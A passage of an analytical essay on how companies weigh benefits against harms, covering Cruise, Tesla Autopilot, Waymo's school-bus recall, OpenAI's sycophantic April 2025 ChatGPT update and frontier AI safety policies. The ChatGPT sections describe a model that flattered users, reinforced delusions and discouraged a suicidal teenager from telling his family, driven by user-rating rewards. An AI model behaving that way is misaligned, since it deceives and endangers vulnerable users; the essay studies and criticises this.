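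Cruise meets the first condition of the three-part test, since its leaders knew about the harm by the next morning. It doesn't clearly meet the second, because the findings describe leaders preoccupied with a human driver's guilt, but don't describe anyone arguing that the lives Cruise would save outweighed the woman's injuries. On the third condition, Cruise's cars stayed on California's roads until the state suspended its permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled and updated the software in November. Quinn Emanuel did not examine how safe the cars were, so its report can't show whether anyone properly weighed stopping them sooner.

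The comparison with human drivers may still have done some damage. People who spend their days asking whether humans or machines drive worse saw the Nissan as the important part of the story, while a regulator wanted to know what the Cruise car did next.

### Tesla and Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a human driver is supposed to watch the road. IIHS points out that such partial automation carries different risks from a driverless taxi, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the system too much. The safety record of Waymo's driverless taxis is therefore not evidence that Autopilot is safe.

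Tesla has published its own comparison for years. For the second quarter of 2025 it reported one crash every 6.69 million miles with Autopilot in use, against a US average of one every 702,000 miles. Tesla generally counts only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the US average includes police-reported crashes of all kinds. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. If only those are counted, the US average becomes one crash every 3.9 million miles, and Tesla's advantage falls from ninefold to less than twofold. Even that may overstate the advantage, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile.

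Tesla has used claims of benefit to defend releasing Autopilot and to respond to particular deaths. In his 2016 "Master Plan, Part Deux", published about two months after a driver using Autopilot was killed, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or legal liability. After another driver died in March 2018, Tesla said in a blog post about the crash that if all cars were as safe as Teslas, about 900,000 lives would be saved worldwide each year. Even if that estimate were correct, it would not show whether Autopilot needed a better way to check that drivers were paying attention.

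The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order recalls, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other manufacturers monitor drivers better and restrict their driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for. In 2020 the NTSB complained that only Tesla had not replied. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla in April 2024. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and it said that Tesla's system was too permissive for its weak check on drivers' attention. Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls, but crashes continued, so NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the changes worked.

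One of the crashes led to a jury trial. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame, since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the verdict was "wrong" and would set back automotive safety. It said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the award.

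The jury evidently put most of the blame on McGee, but it also held Tesla partly responsible for a kind of inattention that investigators had warned the company about two years before the crash.

Tesla comes closer to passing the three-part test than any company discussed so far. It knew of the harm, its chief executive gave the product's benefit as a reason for releasing it, and rivals had shown that a fix was feasible. GM, for example, had been selling a system with a camera that tracked the driver's eyes since 2017. It is less clear whether Tesla met the last condition by dismissing the fix without weighing it. When the Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that Tesla had rejected eye-tracking partly because of its cost, Musk replied that the company had found it ineffective. If so, Tesla did make an incremental comparison, though perhaps a poor one, since it later began using a cabin camera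 for the same purpose. Settling the question would require Tesla's internal records from the time.

### Waymo and the school buses

At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. "I think that society will," she said. She added that the challenge was making sure society has "a high enough bar on safety that companies are held to". Her first remark is a prediction about public opinion, though it sounds callous when quoted alone. The prediction is probably correct, since people already tolerate tens of thousands of deaths caused by human drivers, but we can't infer from it how Waymo treats a fault it could fix.

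A better test of that was already under way. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars were designed to stop too, but also to avoid getting in the way of buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were blocking it, and drove on past. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives this sequence:

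- **22 September:** Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case.
- **October:** Engineers noticed that such cases were increasing and found the cause.
- **30 October:** A safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release.
- **5–17 November:** Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- **2 December:** Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall, after looking at information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

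Police or school authorities had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone. A parent in Austin therefore could not have learned of the fault from Waymo's crash statistics, including the 82% and 95% figures. Those statistics also pool data from every software version the company has ever used without a driver.

According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district wrote that one Waymo car had passed a bus while a student was "still in the road", and that five incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that the problem was fixed. The district asked Waymo to stop running during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo refused because it believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In a statement announcing the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, first cited the company's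 strong record on pedestrian injuries, then said its cars should behave better.

Waymo might have been right to refuse to pause for the school run. By its figures, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars have 0.52. Its cars had driven about 21 million miles there by June 2026. If the pause had removed a tenth of those miles, and average human drivers had made the same trips instead, there would have been about six more injury crashes, with roughly a 30% chance that at least one was serious. The pause would also have spared children crossing in front of a bus some danger from Waymo's cars, but nobody has measured how much. Six more injury crashes might be worth accepting to save a child's life, but not to remove a tiny risk. Waymo has not published a comparison of this kind, so outsiders can't tell whether it made one.

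The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The human baseline for this offence is therefore poor, but that would be a weak defence for a company whose main selling point is that its cars drive better than people.

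In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the November 2025 fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) rightly notes that opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and that the total number of incidents remains confidential.

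Waymo's response to the software fault doesn't meet the three-part test, which is to its credit. Waymo knew about the fault and could have pointed to its excellent average record, but it wrote a fix within weeks. The fix may have been inadequate, but that would be an engineering failure and wouldn't prove that anyone had discounted the harm. Whether Waymo's refusal to pause meets the test is less clear. The company knew of the danger and turned down a feasible precaution while advertising its overall record, but the public evidence doesn't show that it refused because of that record.

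### Whether a better average excuses a particular mistake

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, objects to judging these cars by their average safety record. He and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a safe car must also avoid driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Thirty years of careful driving do not excuse a human driver in court for running a red light and killing someone. Koopman thinks the company behind a computer driver should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver.

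The usual reply is that a death caused by a drunk driver is just as bad as one caused by software. If a strict standard for individual mistakes keeps a much safer car off the road, more people die. A company can also correct a mistake across its whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving.

The reply is persuasive about whether to allow the cars at all. Waymo's average safety record should count for a great deal there, and Koopman's standard would do harm if regulators took it to mean that one negligent act must take a whole fleet off the road. But someone injured by a negligent manoeuvre wants compensation and a repair, not a ban, and a company can provide both while its other cars keep driving. Because the company can update every car at once, it can repair the fault and keep nearly all of the benefit, which makes a good average an even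 weaker excuse for failing to do so.

Waymo does not officially rely on average crash comparisons either, and says they are not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough to release. It bases that decision on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by test results, that no unreasonable risk remains. Waymo itself decides what counts as unreasonable, so the quality of its judgment matters more than the size of the crash figure on its website.

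## User metrics against expert warnings: the April 2025 ChatGPT update

Waymo counts injuries, whereas OpenAI approved an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in April 2025 mainly because the users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's own testers had thought something was wrong with the model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

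The April 2025 update is the best-documented case of an AI developer overruling its testers, but most of the evidence is of the two weakest kinds in the earlier ranking. One main source is OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which deserves more trust than most corporate statements because it admits a mistake. The other is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

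### How the update became sycophantic

A *sycophantic* model tells users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as a tendency to endorse a false belief the user has signalled. OpenAI also uses the word for flattery and for encouraging harmful moods.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. For such updates, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good replies. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, the model writes replies to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

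An example with invented scores shows how an extra signal can make training favour flattery. Suppose OpenAI's main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2w. Training favours honesty when w is below 0.4 and flattery when it is above. Several small changes that each look harmless can together push the total weight past 0.4. OpenAI's early explanation similarly said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

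Engineers working on a different chatbot had the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained on those clicks learns to flatter. Users also skip the button when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question. The engineers stopped training directly on the clicks and used them only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

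*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story, describes a shift inside OpenAI from professionals' evaluations towards one-click feedback from users. According to the story, some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was so popular. Users preferred early versions of GPT-4o that engineers had trained heavily this way, but those versions showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

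### What OpenAI checked before the launch

OpenAI put each update through four kinds of checks. The April results come from OpenAI's own account, except those for the safety evaluations, which come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
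| Expert checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users get the new version | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process. Its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

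The safety evaluations were designed mostly to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help. This left a gap for people who are losing touch with reality and ask the chatbot to confirm a delusion, because they aren't trying to misuse it.

### The decision to launch

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that the tracking was controversial at first because researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

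Engineers made many versions of the April update and tried a handful on users. A version that staff called HH performed best. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. In its account, OpenAI mentions that A/B tests measure usage patterns, but it doesn't say that HH brought people back more often.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said the team had found that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

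OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The difference matters because overruling a team that has named a problem is worse than overruling a few people who feel uneasy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results, but only the messages would show whether it did.

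OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". The burden of proof was on the testers, as it had been on the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch.

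OpenAI finished releasing the updated version, HH, on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version, GG, on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

### Why the A/B test could not show the harm

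Suppose an update seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A test on 50,000 people would include about five of them. If all five were distressed enough to stop using ChatGPT, the share of users who came back would fall by 0.01 percentage points. If the test compared two groups of 50,000, with about half the users returning each day, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by 0.3 points, about 30 times as much. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 1 in 10,000 of them is 50,000 people.

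The five people might instead rate the harmful reply highly because it agreed with them, and come back the next day. The harm would then improve the figures, and a larger test would only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and had 981 people use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, but it means a product manager can't assume that someone who comes back every day is doing well.

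A test could have detected a harm this rare if OpenAI had counted it directly. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has a crisis with the old version and 2 in 10,000 with the new one. Two groups of about 235,000 users each would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Together, the groups would make up less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material.

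Even a count of harms would have taken time, because a delusion that a user builds up over weeks of conversation will not appear in a test that ends after a few days. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Developers can check for rare and slow harms more quickly by writing difficult test conversations, in which a user describes a delusion or asks for praise of a terrible plan, and checking the replies before anyone is exposed to the model. This would also avoid knowingly running an experiment that harms additional users.

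### How many users were at risk

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among its users in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure given in the New York Times. The last column gives the results of a comparison in which clinicians rated replies to difficult conversations.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Undesired replies, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
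|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% fewer |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% fewer |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% fewer |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimate of 1.2 million shows how many people could be hurt if the model answered badly. If 1% of them received a reply that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people a week. The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot, and some of the 1.2 million may have received good advice.

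OpenAI warned that its estimates might change a lot, because small errors matter when an event is rare. If the true rate of suicidal planning were 0.05%, a detector that caught every case but also wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 other users would give an estimate of 0.15%. Missed cases would lower the estimate. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the New York Times that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of these people will never have a crisis over a chatbot, but constant agreement could affect many more people than already show symptoms in a given week.

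The last column is the most useful for judging OpenAI's earlier decisions because it suggests that much of the harm was avoidable. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over long conversations.

### Whether this was a net-benefit claim

In the accounts of the launch, people at OpenAI argue that users preferred HH, but no one argues that ChatGPT does more good than harm. An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, later linked preference to benefit when she said the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This reasoning treats popularity as a measure of benefit. It often is one, since people abandon a tool that wastes their time, but people may also return to something that is bad for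 them, and the return rate doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The return rate is also a commercial measure. OpenAI needs more people to use ChatGPT and pay for it, so an executive who wanted to help users and one who wanted revenue would both have chosen HH. The available evidence isn't enough to tell the two motives apart.

OpenAI reasoned better than most of the companies discussed so far in one respect. An A/B test compares a new version with the existing one, and nobody defended HH by pointing to all the good ChatGPT already did. The comparison failed because it omitted the harm, much as GM's engineers omitted the danger of stalling from their business cases.

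The knowledge condition of the three-part test is partly met. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and in March Altman had passed on puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. This suggests OpenAI knew of a bad tendency, but it doesn't prove that the people who approved HH knew the tendency was hurting anyone. The benefit condition is met only if user approval counts as a benefit.

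OpenAI considered holding the update back, but its account mentions only two options, to launch or to withhold. It could also have kept GG for another week or two while the testers worked out what was bothering them and someone wrote a test for it. The delay would have had little downside, because OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

It is reasonable to trust users, especially on qualities they can judge for themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and experts can mistake their own taste for good judgment. A company that stopped every release because a tester felt uneasy would hold back many real improvements. But the case for trusting users is weak for flattery, because a user who enjoys it is poorly placed to notice the problem.

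A few days later, OpenAI made a decision that looks more like a net-benefit claim. It restored GG, which was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it. If so, the company knew of the fault, cited a benefit and turned down an available alternative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say who gave that reason, and returning to the most recent earlier version was a sensible emergency measure. OpenAI also said it was already testing new fixes. But some version of GPT-4o remained the default until August, and during those months ChatGPT continued to encourage some users' delusions.

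### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert checks, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce the known limitations of even small updates.

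There is good evidence that it improved the model and its tests:

- **August 2025:** GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. It was less validating and challenged delusional thinking more often.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower models that follow safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).
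- **October 2025:** It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models.

Later, OpenAI introduced safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognise harmful intent across separate conversations.

These measures don't show whether OpenAI has kept the promise about qualitative signals. That promise applies when the numbers look good but experienced people are still worried. Most of the improvements are better numbers. The clearest proof that OpenAI has kept the promise would be an update it held back because its testers disliked it. The October 2025 post does not mention one, although a company has little reason to announce an update it never released.

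OpenAI has sometimes acted against its users' preferences. It kept GPT-5 as the default when some people complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. It later decided to retire GPT-4o altogether, despite some users' attachment to it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, cried at the news and says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. His story should count as a benefit of GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that the model needed to flatter people to help him.

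Other evidence suggests that the old pressure returned quickly. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message and memo to the New York Times. The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

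In December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over competition from Google and telling them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues took this as an instruction to rely more on the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They added that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that the memo also called for OpenAI to top rankings such as LM Arena, where users pick the better of two replies.

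Neither memo breaks the promise, because a company can gain users by making its product better, and "better use" could mean more careful use. But a growth target gives managers a reason to approve the next version that users like, and testers who object will need someone senior to support them.

### The lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count does not measure how common such cases are.

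One of the dead was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* adds that the company had failed to block some content because its software underestimated the severity.

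HH was available for only about four days, so it can't explain conversations that began in March or went on through the summer. The suits are relevant here mainly for their claims about how OpenAI designed and released ChatGPT over a longer period. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits against the company in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

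In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Documents proving this would be stronger evidence than anything now public about the April 2025 launch.

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. But the states coordinated the filings, share lawyers and use long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

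The states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was. They say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged some people to hurt themselves or others. They also claim that OpenAI made it agreeable to win users' trust, and that this gave its bad advice more influence over vulnerable people. No court has ruled on these claims, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* stressed when the states filed them. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). California filed its own suit in November over the safeguards in OpenAI's AI development.

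In reply to the eight states, OpenAI said it has "industry-leading" protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

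The protections are a relevant answer to the states, and a court can examine how well they work. The two usage figures are not relevant, because the states' complaint is about the teenagers who use ChatGPT differently from most. If 99 teenagers spend 12 minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends five hours, the average for all 100 is just under 15 minutes.

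## How benefits count in AI developers' release rules

When OpenAI launched the sycophantic ChatGPT update, it had release rules for a few severe dangers, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, but none that could stop a release because of flattery. Other developers have published similar rules, known as *frontier safety policies*, which name the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve of these policies and gives their purpose as keeping risk at "an acceptable level".

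A company could let benefits offset risk, accepting more risk from a more useful model, or it could set a risk limit that stays the same however useful the model is. Google openly appeals to benefits. OpenAI's main safety framework instead ties release to safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Google's benefit clause

Google's *AI Principles* commit the company to developing and deploying AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google adopted a similar principle in 2018, and the current wording was still in place on 24 September 2026, according to *Deploy models where benefits outweigh risks*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

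This is a total comparison with a safety margin. B must exceed H multiplied by some number k, and "substantially" implies that k is well above 1. Google doesn't give a value for k, but if it were 5, the product in the earlier worked example would pass with or without the restriction. The clause therefore gives no reason to adopt the restriction, even though doing so would save 45 more lives a year.

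The clause also permits more harm as a product becomes more useful. If k is 5, a product that prevents 1,000 deaths is allowed to cause up to 200, and one that prevents 2,000 is allowed to cause up to 400. The people who die could all be people who get no benefit from the product.

Google's standard is still stricter than a bare net-benefit claim, since a product that saved 1,000 people and killed 900 would have a net benefit but fail the standard. Google lists it under the heading "Bold innovation", as a description of what the company wants to build. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also uses a separate safety framework alongside the principles for its most capable models.

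### Google DeepMind's safety framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. It sets *critical capability levels* for these dangers, meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. Since April 2026 it has also set some lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

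If tests show that a model has reached none of these levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. If a model reaches a level for misuse, the company must make the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. It must also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without Google's safeguards.

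Google DeepMind's rules explicitly include benefits at the security step. The company can protect the weights to the level it recommends, decide that its existing security is adequate because it at least matches what other developers give similar models, or decide that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". In an open release, a company publishes the weights for anyone to download. This has real benefits, since researchers can study the model closely and businesses can run it on their own computers. But the benefit clause applies to the kind of release that is hardest to correct, because the company can't recall the copies if it has misjudged the danger, whereas Waymo could update every car and Merck could withdraw Vioxx.

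The clause replaces only the security requirement. A model with dangerous abilities must still pass the separate assessment of its remaining risk, and an honest assessor would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

Developers also count benefits less visibly, when they consider a precaution's "costs to innovation". Google DeepMind recommends the same moderate level of security for the weights of models that could greatly assist cyberattacks as for those that could assist biological attacks. It thinks stronger security for the cyber models would probably hold back innovation too much to be justified, because defenders can use AI too and society can adapt after a theft. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully replace one of its AI research teams, even if this holds back innovation substantially.

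The framework comes closer to an incremental comparison than the AI Principles do. But it doesn't estimate the added benefits or drawbacks of each precaution, so an outsider can't check the result.

The framework also does not identify who decides. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and describes the governance structure in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new lower levels and stronger security but calls the governance section thin and notes that the company relies heavily on its own judgment.

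### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It applies to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with smaller harms.

Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert design a new pathogen. OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

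The framework often mentions benefits, noting for example that the same biological knowledge could lead to cures and the same hacking skills could protect computers. But its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them do not depend on how large those benefits are. A model that reached the Critical threshold would be subject to the same halt whether it could cure cancer or had no benefits at all.

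OpenAI's rule is less fixed than that makes it look, because someone has to judge what "sufficiently" means. OpenAI does not require zero risk, and nobody would accept any risk of thousands of deaths from a product with no value. So whoever decides that the remaining risk is small enough must be assuming that the model has some value, but the framework doesn't specify how much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

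OpenAI's process is clearer than Google DeepMind's. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI also says it publishes its findings with each frontier release. But as at Google DeepMind, the people who decide work for the company that wants to sell the model, whereas a drug company has to persuade a government agency.

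Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing "high risk" models after taking steps to reduce the danger. The change may be smaller than it sounds if those steps lower the risk to what OpenAI used to call medium.

| | Google: AI Principles | Google DeepMind: safety framework | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework |
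|---|---|---|---|
| May benefits offset a risk? | Yes, if they are substantially larger | Yes, for open release of weights; innovation costs also affect how much security it recommends | No explicit clause in the thresholds |
| What limits the risk? | The size of the benefit | An "acceptable" level, which the company judges | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" it; development halts at Critical until OpenAI specifies them |
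| Who decides? | Google | An unnamed "governance function" | Leadership, on an internal group's advice, with board oversight |
| What does the company share? | The clause requires nothing | It aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | Findings with each frontier release |
| Do rivals' models matter? | The clause doesn't mention them | Yes, in judging misuse risk and security | Yes, if overall risk does not rise |

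### How marginal risk works

The last row of the table depends on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The idea is sensible because a chatbot that repeats a recipe anyone can find in a library adds little danger, and a company that blocked it would lose something useful and gain almost no safety.

Suppose a developer is worried that its new model could help someone carry out a biological attack. To estimate the marginal risk, it would:

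1. choose a baseline, meaning the tools attackers would have without the new model
2. estimate the yearly chance of an attack with those tools
3. estimate the chance once the new model is available, with its safeguards working as well as tests suggest
4. subtract one from the other and compare the difference with the largest increase it will accept.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack was 1.0% with the tools of 2021, is 1.6% now because of models that rivals have since released, and would be 1.7% with the new model. The new model would add 0.1 percentage points to today's risk, while AI as a whole would have added 0.7 points since 2021. A developer that accepts increases of up to 0.2 points would release the model if it used today's risk as the baseline, but withhold it if it used the 2021 risk.

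OpenAI uses the older baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. Its biological threshold is based on how much the model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI will also track a danger in this way only if the harm is "net new", meaning that attackers could not cause it using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria. Meta's 2025 framework used a similar test, based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google DeepMind measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI.

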